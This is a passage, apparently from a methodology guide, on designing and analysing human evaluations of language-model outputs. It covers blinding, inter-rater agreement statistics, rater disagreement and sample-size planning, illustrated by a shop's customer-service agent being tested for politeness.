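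*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) examined how consistently outsiders rate conversations. The researchers recruited 124 crowdworkers to rate 200 written conversations in which one person recommends films to another. Each worker read ten conversations, including one the researchers knew to be poor, and rated them on 18 dimensions from the point of view of the person looking for a film. After removing seven careless workers, the researchers had 1,053 sets of ratings, about five per conversation.

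Their reliability figures give the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between conversations, and not from strict or lenient raters or from noise:

| Dimension | One rater | Average of about five raters |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Trust | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 |

Müller and colleagues follow a guideline that treats reliability below 0.50 as poor. By that standard, a single outsider's rating was unreliable on every dimension, and even five outsiders' ratings were not enough for rapport and humanness. Raters also tended to give similar scores for satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the system, as if repeating one overall impression. A long questionnaire may therefore add little when raters only read transcripts.

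Both speakers in every conversation were human, so humanness probably varied little, leaving raters few differences to agree on. The study had no ratings from the original speakers, so it can't show whether the outsiders' averages were right.

### Preventing avoidable errors

Raters who know which replies come from the new model may see the improvement they expect, so the engineers should hide the source. In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three annotators scored 50 pairs of texts without knowing which model wrote each text, its automated scores or the other annotators' judgments. The order within each pair was random, so a habit of favoring the first text would not systematically favor either model. Blinding can still fail if raters can identify the model from the text, for example if every reply from the new model opens with "Dear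 customer".

The replies also need to be matched for content. If the old agent's replies answered furious complaints and the new agent's answered questions about opening hours, the new ones would seem more polite even without any training. The shop's first test didn't rule this out.

In *Gesture Generation (Still) Needs Improved Human Evaluation Practices*, Nagy, Voss and colleagues (2025) show how much it can matter to keep other qualities the same when raters judge one. In an earlier competition, raters scored how well a character's gestures suited its speech. They were told to ignore how human the movement looked, but their scores still had a correlation of more than 0.5 with it. Nagy and colleagues instead showed the same movement twice, once with its own speech and once with different speech in the same voice, and asked which fitted better, so realistic movement could no longer raise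 the score. Guessing would give a score of 50%. Recordings of real people reached about 74%, the best two of six systems about 60%, and three systems did no better than chance. Earlier papers had reported results close to or above the human level for five of the six.

The recordings of real people served as a *hidden reference*, a human example that raters judge without knowing it is human. The shop can mix in replies by its own employees. An average of 4.1 for the agent is much more impressive if the employees average 3.6 than if they average 4.8. MUSHRA, a listening test described in *Automatic design optimization of preference-based subjective evaluation with online learning* (2024), also adds a deliberately poor sample. Even this doesn't keep the scale completely stable. Cooper and Yamagishi cite a study in which scores shifted with the other samples, although the reference points stayed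 the same.

To catch careless raters, Müller and colleagues included questions that told people which answer to select. *ESC-Skills* (2026), on emotional support conversations, repeated 5% of the items and excluded anyone whose two answers differed by at least two points on more than 20% of the repeats. Engineers should set such rules before they see any results, or they could end up removing the raters who disagree with them.

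*ESC-Skills* also began with five practice items that had reference scores. Such practice helps people apply a definition consistently, but if the engineers want to learn customers' own taste, it would teach customers the engineers' taste instead. A pilot with a few replies is useful in either case because it exposes confusing questions while the engineers can still change them.

Developers shouldn't pick the examples, since they are likely to remember the replies that turned out well. Someone else should draw the examples at random and keep the first reply that each system gives.

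### A protocol for the shop's agent

The engineers' new plan uses choices to test for improvement, and ratings and employees' replies to judge how polite the agent has become.

| Decision | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| Claim | Customers find the trained agent's wording more polite than the old agent's, and about as polite as that of the shop's employees. |
| Examples | An analyst outside the training team draws 100 customer messages at random, none of them used in training. Both agents and an employee answer each message once. |
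| Raters | Recent customers, in separate groups for choices and ratings. Three trained staff from another department answer the four yes-or-no questions about recognition, choice, fit and blame. |
| Choice | "A polite reply treats the customer as someone whose problem is real and whose time and choices matter. Which reply fits this better?" Raters can answer "much better" or "slightly better" for either reply, or "no difference". Each pair answers the same message and sets the trained agent against the old agent or the employee. |
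| Rating | Raters see the same definition, then "How polite is this reply?", from 1 (very impolite) to 5 (very polite), with a label on every point. |
| Participants | The shop randomly assigns live customers to the old or the trained agent, and asks them the rating question about their own conversation. |
| Blinding and order | Nobody who rates the 300 replies knows who or what wrote them. Software shuffles the replies and the left and right positions. |
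| Attention checks | Raters see 5% of items twice and answer two questions that tell them what to select. The engineers write down the rules for excluding raters in advance. |
| Pilot | Ten customers and the three staff try the questions on 20 other messages. The engineers fix unclear wording, discard these ratings, and use them only to plan the number of raters. Only the staff get practice items with reference scores. |
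| Reporting | The engineers publish the exact questions and labels, who the raters were, how many they excluded and why, the number of ratings per reply, and the statistical test. |

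## Measuring how far raters agree

The shop's plan will produce yes-or-no answers from three trained staff and customer ratings from 1 to 5. Before averaging any of these, the engineers should check whether another person would have given the same answers. *Inter-rater agreement* is how closely different people's ratings of the same item match, usually corrected for chance.

### Four statistics

*Percent agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Suppose two of the staff, Ana and Ben, answer the "choice" question for 100 replies. Both say yes to 50 and no to 30, and they disagree about the other 20, so their agreement is 80%. With three raters, researchers usually average this figure over the three pairs.

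Some of that agreement is luck. Ana and Ben each said yes to 60 replies. If they had picked those 60 at random, they would still have agreed on about 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the replies. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For Ana and Ben, kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to understand in terms of disagreements. Ana and Ben disagreed 20 times, which is 42% of the 48 disagreements expected by chance, and kappa is 1 minus that share.

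Kappa suits two raters who sort the same items into categories. A weighted version gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale. For three or more raters, many papers use Fleiss' kappa. Vanbelle and colleagues point out that, despite its name, it extends Scott's pi, which assumes that all raters are equally inclined to say yes. A paper should therefore name the version it uses.

*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

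α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is the average distance between two ratings of the same item, and expected disagreement is the average distance between two ratings drawn at random from the whole set. Researchers choose a distance that fits the data. It is 0 or 1 for yes-or-no answers and usually the squared difference for numerical ratings, so a pair of ratings of 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as a pair of 1 and 2. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits the shop's customers if each rates only some of the replies.

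The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) also suits numerical ratings. It splits the variation in the scores into real differences between items, differences in how strict the raters are, and everything else:

ICC = V(items) / (V(items) + V(raters) + V(error))

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics, lists six common variants of the ICC. Some leave out V(raters), so a strict rater and a lenient one can still count as agreeing perfectly. Some measure the reliability of the average of k raters, and so divide V(raters) and V(error) by k. This is why Müller and colleagues' averages were so much more reliable than single ratings. An ICC is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper specifies the variant.

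### Why a correlation is not agreement

Suppose one customer rates four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another rates the same replies 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation between their ratings is 1, because the second customer's are always one point higher. But they never give a reply the same rating, so their percent agreement is 0 and kappa is −0.23. Alpha with squared distances is 0.71. The ICC is 0.77 if the second customer's leniency counts as disagreement and 1 if it doesn't.

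If each customer rates replies from both the old and the trained agent, a lenient customer raises both averages equally, so the engineers may only need customers to rank the replies similarly. Leniency does affect the result if different customers rate each agent, or if the shop wants to claim that its agent scores above 4, and a correlation between customers' ratings would not show it.

### When the feature is rare

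The shop's agent now rarely blames customers. Ana and Ben check 1,000 of its turns in live conversations and mark those that contain blame:

| | Ben marks blame | Ben does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana marks blame** | 3 | 22 |
| **Ana does not** | 22 | 953 |

Ana and Ben agreed on 956 of 1,000 turns, or 95.6%. But each marked only 25 turns, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.025² + 0.975² = 0.95125. Kappa is therefore 0.00475 / 0.04875, or about 0.10. Ana and Ben disagreed on 44 turns, and two people who each marked 25 turns at random would disagree on about 49.

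Almost all of the turns they agree on are ones where neither saw blame. *Positive agreement* leaves those turns out. It is twice the number of turns that both marked, divided by the total number of marks. Here it is 6 / 50, or 12%, so when one of them marked a turn, there is only a 12% chance that the other did too. The equivalent figure for unmarked turns, *negative agreement*, is 97.7%.

Statisticians call high agreement with low kappa the kappa paradox, and some think the problem lies in how kappa is calculated. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes the objection that kappa treats raters as if they always guessed, when they may agree on the common answer because they correctly recognize it. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends another statistic, Gwet's AC1, when one answer makes up more than 60% of the total. For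 Ana and Ben, AC1 is 0.95.

The critics are right that a low kappa doesn't prove that the raters are careless. Suppose Ana and Ben each make a random mistake on one turn in 44. If only two or three of the 1,000 turns really contained blame, their ratings would almost exactly match the table above. If half of the turns contained blame, the same error rate would give a kappa of 0.91. Successful training can lower kappa because it leaves the raters with fewer cases of blame to agree on. The ICC also falls when all the replies are about equally polite.

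But the low kappa does show a problem with the labels. In that scenario, about nine in ten of the turns that Ana marked would be mistakes, so the engineers couldn't use her marks to study when the agent blames people. An AC1 of 0.95 doesn't show this problem. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also warns that AC1 values are not comparable with kappa values, so they have to be interpreted separately.

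The engineers should report all four counts, positive and negative agreement, and kappa with a confidence interval. The 95% interval for kappa runs from about −0.03 to 0.22, so even 1,000 turns don't rule out chance agreement. The engineers can then ask the third staff member to judge the 47 turns that Ana or Ben marked. They can also build a separate set with many likely cases, such as replies to angry customers, to find out whether the two raters recognize the same blame when it occurs often. They should report agreement on that set separately, because it doesn't describe ordinary conversations. High agreement with a low chance-corrected score is common in practice. For example, *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.57% agreement but an alpha of 0.101 for chatbots' explicit references to a relationship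 with the user.

### Four causes of low agreement

When a feature is common but agreement is still low, the raters may be careless, the guidelines may be unclear, the items may be ambiguous, or people may really see the quality differently. Engineers can test for each of these causes.

The repeated items in the shop's plan expose **careless raters**, who contradict themselves even on easy items. Disagreeing with the other raters is weaker evidence of carelessness. Vanbelle and colleagues analyze an example in which five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. Pairs agree on 73% of the recordings on average, but on 88% once one obstetrician is left out. That obstetrician called 60% of the recordings abnormal, while the others called between 30% and 45% abnormal. The obstetrician could be careless or could have a lower threshold for concern. Repeating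 the recordings later would help distinguish the two, because only a rater with a consistent threshold would tend to give the same answers again. The remedy for carelessness is to exclude the rater and recruit a replacement.

If the **guidelines are unclear**, each rater is self-consistent, but raters disagree with each other about one type of item, such as replies that ask for a photo. When asked to explain their ratings, they interpret the rule differently. Engineers can test whether the wording is the cause by rewriting the rule and randomly giving new raters either the old or the new version, with the same replies. If raters agree more under the new version, the old wording was at fault. The staff then have to rate the earlier replies again, because their old ratings followed a different rule.

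The rule works for most replies, but a few **ambiguous items** divide raters of every kind. *ADAB* (Al-Khalifa, Ghezaiel and colleagues, 2026), a collection of Arabic texts labeled for politeness, gives the example of a word that can mean "well wishes" or a sarcastic "good riddance". To find out why raters disagree on such an item, the engineers keep the instructions the same and show raters more of the conversation. If agreement rises, the raters lacked information, and the remedy is to give everyone that context. If the split remains and raters change their own answers when they see the item again, the reply is probably ambiguous. The engineers should then record the split, because customers will probably read the reply in both ways too.

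**Real differences between people** remain even when raters have clear rules and full context, and each person's answers stay stable. A difference between groups, such as native speakers and second-language customers, can be checked by seeing whether it reappears with new raters and new replies. *Identifying clusters of raters with a common notion* sorted people who diagnose erosive tooth wear into four clusters. Some clusters reported wear more often than others. But for two of the clusters, each reported wear more often than the other in some cases, so correcting for strictness would not have removed the differences between them.

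When groups of raters have real differences, it is better to report each group separately, because an average can describe none of them. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) compared two language models on the same coding prompts from the viewpoints of four types of user. GPT-5.1 won 91% of comparisons for an advanced user, but only 1% to 8% for the other three. The average, about 26%, is far from all four results. Language models played the users, so these figures only illustrate how far preferences could diverge.

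Some ways of raising agreement can make the validation worse. If the engineers exclude second-language customers because they disagree with the others, the remaining raters will agree more, but the result will leave out some of the agent's users. If the engineers write a strict rule for an ambiguous sentence, the staff will all give the same answer, but customers will still read the sentence in two ways.

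### Noise or information

Researchers disagree about how to treat differences between raters. The traditional approach is to assume that each item has one correct label, often called the gold label, and to treat disagreement as noise. On this view, better instructions and training should reduce the noise, and averaging or discussion should remove the rest.

In a study by Al-Khalifa and colleagues, two linguists with doctorates sorted 10,000 Arabic texts into polite, neutral and impolite. They practiced on 100 texts, then each labeled about 100 a day and met by video to discuss that day's disagreements and agree on labels. The process took nine months.

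The *perspectivist* approach keeps each person's answer because people with different backgrounds may disagree for good reasons. James cites large differences between countries in which English texts people label as hate speech. Under this approach, a model should learn to predict how a particular person would rate a text, rather than predict one label for everybody.

Perspectivist models do not predict all raters equally well. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 prediction methods on 46 sets of ratings, including the English politeness ratings by Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues. Predictions were worse for raters who disagreed more with others. There was no significant evidence that they were worse for raters who had supplied fewer ratings, so collecting more answers from people with unusual views might not solve the problem.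 But careless raters also disagree with others, and no method can predict random answers, so some of the effect may be noise. Perspectivist studies therefore also need repeated items, to check whether each rater answers consistently.

The shop can use both approaches. Ana and Ben are applying a written definition, so their disagreements about blame are mostly errors to reduce. The customers are reporting how polite a reply seems to them, so any differences between them are part of the result.

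### Two politeness figures that don't compare

The two linguists reached a kappa of 0.703 on a sample of 2,000 of the Arabic texts. If they used each of the three labels about as often as it appears in the finished collection, they gave the same label to roughly 87% of the sample.

For *TyDiP*, Srinivasan and Choi (2022) collected politeness scores for 500 requests between Wikipedia editors in each of nine languages. Three native speakers scored each request from −3 to 3 in half-point steps. The rank correlation between pairs of raters averaged 0.46, ranging from 0.33 for Tamil to 0.60 for Korean.

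Al-Khalifa and colleagues call their kappa of 0.703 slightly higher than this rank correlation of 0.46, and suggest that expertise and training may explain the gap. The explanation is plausible, but comparing these two numbers can't support it because they measure different things. Kappa measures how often two people chose exactly the same one of three labels, beyond chance, while rank correlation measures how similarly two people ordered a set of requests, ignoring any constant difference between their scores. There is no general way to convert one into the other.

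The texts also differed. The Arabic ones range from blessings to threats, while the Wikipedia ones are all requests, which probably vary less in politeness. A narrower range tends to lower a correlation even if the raters are equally good. To learn whether training helps, researchers would have to give trained and untrained raters the same texts and scale, and calculate the same statistic for both groups.

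A comparison within Srinivasan and Choi's study is more informative because the raters, scale and statistic were the same, although the requests were different. When the raters scored requests in English, their second language, the average correlation was only 0.36. Speakers of eight of the nine languages agreed less about requests in English than about those in their own language, while Tamil speakers agreed slightly more about English.

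### Agreement without validity

Raters can agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing, as the two who counted courtesy words did. Training raters to follow a superficial rule has the same effect. Al-Khalifa and colleagues' guidelines describe a neutral text as one that "lacks explicit politeness markers". Two annotators who follow that wording closely could both label a considerate message neutral because it has no such marker, even if its reader would find it polite, and each such agreement would raise their kappa.

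Recruitment can also select raters who share a bias. Srinivasan and Choi needed to screen raters in languages that the researchers didn't all speak. They used a classifier trained on English politeness ratings to choose requests that it rated very polite or very impolite, and removed people whose scores were far from its predictions. This is a sensible way to catch careless workers, and speakers of four of the languages checked the process. But if a request sounds polite by English standards and rude by Korean ones, the test could remove Korean raters who scored it as rude. The remaining raters would agree more, partly because they had all passed the same English-based test.

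James warns that a group of similar experts can agree strongly while amplifying their shared biases, and that tight deadlines can inflate agreement because hurried people judge superficially. For example, a rater with three seconds per reply may well check only for the word "please". Agreement statistics cannot detect these problems, so the engineers need evidence from outside the ratings, or at least from raters chosen and trained differently.

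### Where the cut-offs come from

Many papers compare their raters' agreement with a fixed cut-off. The best-known scale comes from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch recommended the scale as a guideline but acknowledged that its divisions were arbitrary.

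The cutoffs of 0.67 and 0.8 come from content analysis, in which trained readers sort texts into categories, and are usually applied to Krippendorff's alpha. By convention, researchers rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8, and discard anything lower. This convention is a fallback for when nobody knows how much harm a wrong conclusion would do. When researchers do know, they should set a higher minimum where the harm would be greater.

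Such advice is easily repeated without its qualifications. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that kappa values above 0.6 are "generally considered acceptable" and those above 0.8 strong. The Arabic linguists' 0.703 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, but under the content analysts' convention, a similar alpha would support only tentative conclusions.

A fixed cut-off also does not account for how common the feature is, which can change kappa greatly. With the same error rate, Ana and Ben had a kappa of 0.10 in one set and 0.91 in another. Nor does a fixed cut-off account for uncertainty in the estimate. The five obstetricians' kappa was 0.45, but its 95% interval, from 0.22 to 0.67, spans three of Landis and Koch's categories.

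The shop should set the minimum agreement it requires according to how it will use the ratings. To compare two agents, the engineers will average many customers' ratings, so they can accept weak agreement between any two customers. If Ana alone decides which replies to remove from the training data, each of her mistakes changes what the agent learns, so she and Ben should agree much more closely before the engineers rely on her. To judge how much agreement to expect, the engineers can compare Ana's answers with the ones she gave to the same questions a week earlier. If that kappa is only 0.7, they can't realistically expect her to reach 0.8 with Ben, and they should simplify the question or have several people answer it.

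## Deciding how many raters and examples are enough

The trained agent's replies averaged 4.1 for politeness, and the old agent's averaged 3.2. Before relying on that gap, the engineers need to know whether it would appear again with different raters and messages.

### Two samples in every study

Every rating study samples both raters and items. The raters represent everyone whose judgment matters, and the items (at the shop, customers' messages and the replies to them) represent everything the agent will have to answer.

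A study needs enough raters and enough examples, because a surplus of one doesn't make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose only three people rate the replies, and one of them favors replies that begin "Dear customer". If they rate 10,000 replies instead of 100, the engineers learn more exactly what these three people like, but that one person's ratings still make up a third of the result. Likewise, if a thousand customers all rate the same three replies, the engineers can learn very precisely how polite those three are, but not how the agent handles a lost parcel if none of the three is about one.

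### Averaging over more raters

The average of several raters is more reliable than one rater's score, and the *Spearman-Brown formula* predicts by how much. If r is the reliability of a single rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If a share r of the variation in one rater's scores reflects real differences between replies, the remaining 1 − r is noise. Averaging the scores of k raters divides the noise by k, so the share that reflects real differences becomes r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which is the same formula rearranged.

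If one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.25, the average of 3 raters' scores has a reliability of 0.50, and the average of 12 reaches 0.80. Each added rater helps less, and qualities on which people barely agree need many raters. In Müller and colleagues' study of film conversations, one outsider's rating had a reliability of 0.30 for satisfaction and 0.12 for humanness. Reaching 0.80 would take 10 raters per conversation for satisfaction and 30 for humanness.

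The formula assumes that the additional raters resemble the existing ones and make independent errors. If all the raters favor long replies, the average will too. The formula also describes how well the ratings separate individual replies, while the shop mainly wants to compare two agents, each averaged over many replies. Averaging over 100 messages cancels much of the noise in single ratings, but one kind remains.

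### An audit of 6,960 ratings

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, found this kind of noise in their own benchmark. Eight language models summed up the emotion of each sentence in one to five emojis, and three fluent Bangla speakers rated from 1 to 5 how well the emojis fitted. All three rated all eight models on the same 290 sentences, giving 6,960 ratings. The models' averages ranged from 3.33 to 3.67.

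The usual way to test such a ranking is to average the three raters' scores for each sentence and then compare the models sentence by sentence. By this test, 19 of the 28 differences between pairs of models were statistically significant, or 13 after correcting for multiple comparisons.

But this test doesn't allow for the possibility that other raters would have preferred other models. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three raters as a sample from a larger population, none of the 28 differences was significant. The calculation compares *mean squares*, which measure how widely a set of averages is spread, scaled so that two of them should be about equal if only chance is at work. The mean square for differences between models was 11.85, far larger than the 0.64 for leftover noise but smaller than the 20.25 for raters' disagreements *about the models*. Treating the raters as a sample means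 comparing the models with those disagreements, so the F ratio is 11.85 divided by 20.25, or 0.59. Chance alone would produce a ratio at least that large 76% of the time (p = 0.76).

The ranking depended heavily on which raters were included. Claude-3-Haiku ranked third with all three raters, first when one was removed, and last when a different one was removed. Removing a single rater changed the winner in two of the three possible cases.

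The raters disagreed partly about the number of emojis. One rater gave about 0.33 points more for each additional emoji, another gave 0.09 more, and the third showed no clear preference. Some models averaged fewer than three emojis and others nearly five, so raters who liked more emojis tended to favor the models that used more. The average number of emojis accounted for 78.7% of the variation between the models' scores. Sadab and Sakhawat then compared models only where two had used equally many emojis for the same sentence. In these 2,599 comparisons, Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from sixth place to first, and the new ranking bore little relation to the old one.

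The lack of significant differences in the audit also doesn't show that the models were equally good, only that three raters were too few to settle the ranking. A test that treats raters as a sample has just three numbers for each pair of models, so the average difference must be at least 4.3 times its standard error to count as significant. Real differences would often fail that test. The count of 19 would be the relevant one if only these raters' opinions mattered, for example if they were the three editors who choose a publisher's narrators.

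### The generalizability coefficient, term by term

*Generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, extends the idea of reliability to several sources of error at once. For a study in which every rater judges every system on the same items, the generalizability coefficient is:

G = V(system) / (V(system) + V(system × rater)/R + V(system × item)/I + V(rest)/(R × I))

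Here V is a variance, R is the number of raters and I is the number of items. G is the share of the variation between the systems' averages that would remain with unlimited raters and items. Its terms are:

- **V(system)**, the real differences between systems.
- **V(system × rater)**, the differences in raters' tastes for particular systems. Only more raters reduce its effect.
- **V(system × item)**, the differences in how well a system handles particular items. Only more items reduce its effect.
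- **V(rest)**, everything else, such as a moment's inattention. More raters or more items reduce its effect.

A strict rater lowers every system's average equally, and so does a difficult item, so neither appears in the formula.

Sadab and Sakhawat calculated a G of 0.336 for their study. They estimated that reaching 0.80, a conventional minimum, would take 27 raters with the same 290 sentences, and that 0.90 would take 70. With three raters, no number of sentences would be enough, because adding sentences doesn't shrink the term for raters' tastes.

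The figure of 27 is probably too low. The standard estimate of V(system) starts with the mean square for systems and subtracts the one for system × rater, because differences in raters' tastes also push the systems' averages apart. This gives 11.85 − 20.25 = −8.40. The full calculation also adds the residual 0.64 and subtracts a mean square for system × item, which can't be negative, so the result stays below zero. Statisticians then set the variance to zero, which makes G zero for any number of raters.

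Using the variance of the eight published averages, about 0.012, as V(system) gives a G close to 0.336. But that variance still includes the differences in taste that the calculation should remove, so it is safer to treat 27 as a lower bound. The bound is also rough, since Sadab and Sakhawat warn that variances estimated from three raters are imprecise.

The shop's engineers can use the same variances to plan their study. Suppose a pilot suggests that V(system × rater) is 0.10, V(system × item) is 0.30 and V(rest) is 0.80. The standard error of the difference between the two agents' averages is then the square root of twice the sum of the three error terms:

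| Customers | Messages | Ratings per agent | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 0.45 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 0.11 |

With only three customers, rating ten times as many messages barely makes the estimate more precise. If the total is fixed at 3,000 ratings, 30 customers rating the same 100 messages give a far more precise estimate than three customers rating the same 1,000. Having 1,000 customers rate the same three messages is the least precise of these options.

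Each rater can rate replies to only some of the messages. If 300 customers each rated both agents' replies to 10 of the 100 messages, the shop would still pay for 3,000 ratings per agent, but the standard error would fall to about 0.08. When raters need little training, it is usually better to recruit many people and ask each for a few ratings.

### Planning for a difference that matters

*Statistical power* is the probability that a study will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for at least 80%.

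For side-by-side choices, Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple rule for 90% power at the usual 5% significance level:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Here n is the number of judgments that favor one side, and δ is how far the true preference is from an even split. If 70% of customers prefer the new agent's replies, δ is 0.20 and the shop needs about 66 judgments. Halving δ quadruples the number needed, so at 60% the shop needs about 263. At 56% it needs about 731.

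The rule doesn't count ties. The shop lets customers answer "no difference", so if a fifth of the answers are ties, it has to collect about 914 judgments to get 731 that state a preference.

It also assumes that the judgments are independent, but a customer who dislikes one agent's style will tend to reject it every time. A standard correction multiplies the required number of judgments by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments per customer and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same customer. If each customer judges 20 pairs and ρ is only 0.05, the requirement rises from 731 judgments to about 1,425, which takes 72 customers.

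Lee applied the rule to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 judgments that weren't ties, six were within 10 percentage points of an even split. The typical pair among those six would need about 500 judgments. Lee also proves that the engineers can't save much money by concentrating on the most revealing messages if all types of message are about equally informative. A set of carefully chosen test questions produced steadier preferences than Arena's open-ended ones, but covered fewer situations.

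Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments to see whether the full study is feasible. If the budget is too small for the full study, developers should report the comparison as underpowered and not conclude that the systems are equal. The pilot's estimate of the margin is imprecise. If 56% of 50 pilot judgments favor the new agent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 70%, so the full study could need only 66 judgments, or there could be no difference to find. The engineers would do better to decide what margin would matter to the shop, say 60%, and plan for that.

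Ignoring who gave each rating makes results look stronger than they are. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, using simulations based on real ratings. In one dataset, the same 123 people had judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations. The researchers simulated two models that predict such judgments, randomly altered 30% of one model's answers, and tested whether they could detect the difference.

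With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when new raters were drawn for each conversation and 0.045 when the same raters were kept throughout, as in the original data. In a second dataset, the same people had rated comments in batches of 20. When the batches were taken into account, the smallest tested number of ratings that gave a significant difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500.

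Pandita and colleagues recommend that people who create evaluation datasets seriously consider collecting more than the usual three to five ratings per item. How many more depends on the measure. Measures that compare the full spread of answers often needed dozens of ratings per item, while some measures based on the most common answer worked best with one. These numbers don't transfer directly to the shop, because its agents write replies rather than predict ratings. But the shop would still be overconfident in its results if it treated 20 ratings from one customer as ratings from 20 customers.

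### Small samples in published research

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined papers from EMNLP 2019, a major conference on language processing, and found 117 comparisons in which people had rated a new system and an older one. In 69% of the experiments, raters saw 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of ratings per item was three.

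To estimate the power of such studies, they simulated many datasets with an assumed true difference and realistic variation between raters and between items. Power is the share of these datasets in which the planned test detects the difference in the right direction. With variation typical of most of the real datasets they used, three raters and 100 items were too few unless the difference was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. That equals 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5, so the shop's difference of 0.9 would only just be large enough.

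Small studies also exaggerate the differences they detect. In an example from Card and colleagues, 65% of people truly prefer system B. A study with 25 people has only about a 30% chance of detecting this preference. At least 18 of the 25 (72%) must choose B for the result to be significant, so every significant result in B's favor overstates the preference. If researchers publish mainly significant results, most of the differences published from such small studies will be exaggerated.

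Many papers contain no statistical test. *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 89 papers on rewriting text in another style, for example to make it more polite. Human evaluation was used in 68 of them, and only 2 of those 68 reported a statistical analysis of it. Five released their raters' judgments.

Little has changed since. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated longer generated texts. Among papers that gave the number of raters, the median was still three. Only 9% of the 284 papers reported statistical measures such as confidence, and none used a power analysis to choose the sample size.

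Conference rules don't require researchers to justify their sample sizes. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compared 22 long-standing concerns about evaluation with the author checklists of two leading venues, ACL and NeurIPS. Neither checklist has an item for the concern that includes statistical power and sample size.

### Repeating published evaluations

The most direct way to check whether a study was large enough is to repeat it with new raters. In the ReproHum project, laboratories in several countries have done this for published human evaluations, using details supplied by the original researchers. Each repetition covers one quality, such as fluency, on one dataset.

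In *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025) report the latest overall results. For each system, they measure how much its scores vary between the original study and the repetitions, as a percentage of their average, corrected for small samples. They call reproducibility good if the average variation is up to about 10%, medium from there to about 30%, and poor above that. Of the 26 evaluations repeated between 2023 and 2025, 8 had good reproducibility, 13 medium and 5 poor. The one test of how natural synthetic speech sounded was medium, at 14.55%. The comparison is approximate because some evaluations had two repetitions and others only one.

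When a study is repeated, the scores can change while the ranking of systems stays the same, or the ranking can change too. In one repetition, new raters gave all three systems much lower readability scores, with one falling from 4.71 to 3.85, but ranked them in the same order. In another, the system that had originally scored highest of six for preserving the meaning of a text, at 90 out of 100, scored lowest, at 46. Only 6 of the 15 pairs of systems kept their order.

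Larger panels tended to give more reproducible results. Among the 14 evaluations with at least seven raters, 13 had a variation below 23. But the evaluations differed in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that panel size was the cause. Three evaluations with only three raters had good reproducibility, while one with more than 130 raters had a variation of 84.78. Raters in that study had to count contradicted facts, and counting tasks generally had poor reproducibility. Choosing between outputs was more reproducible than scoring them separately, with an average variation of 16.35 compared with 23.06.

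*ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024), which repeated an earlier study, shows what a small panel can and can't establish. For each of 40 claims, three doctoral students ranked three explanations of a fact-check by how well each covered the important points. A person wrote one explanation and two models wrote the others. The average ranks were slightly worse than in the original study, but their order was the same. All six raters in the two studies put the same model ahead of the other, but they didn't all agree that the human explanations were best, since one of the new raters preferred the better model's.

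If two systems were equal, three raters would all favor the same one a quarter of the time, and six would do so only 1 time in 32. The repetition therefore made the ranking of the two models considerably more credible, at least for these 40 claims.

### What a small study can support

A study with three raters and 100 replies can detect a large difference, if its confidence interval accounts for variation among both raters and replies. It can also support a claim about only those raters. The shop could say that its three staff members found less blame in the new agent's replies, as long as it didn't extend the claim to customers.

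A small study can find a fault more easily than it can rule one out. One reply that tells a customer to "read the policy properly this time" disproves the claim that the agent never blames anyone. But if 100 randomly chosen replies contain no blame, the agent could still blame customers in up to about 3% of its replies, which would happen every day in a busy shop.

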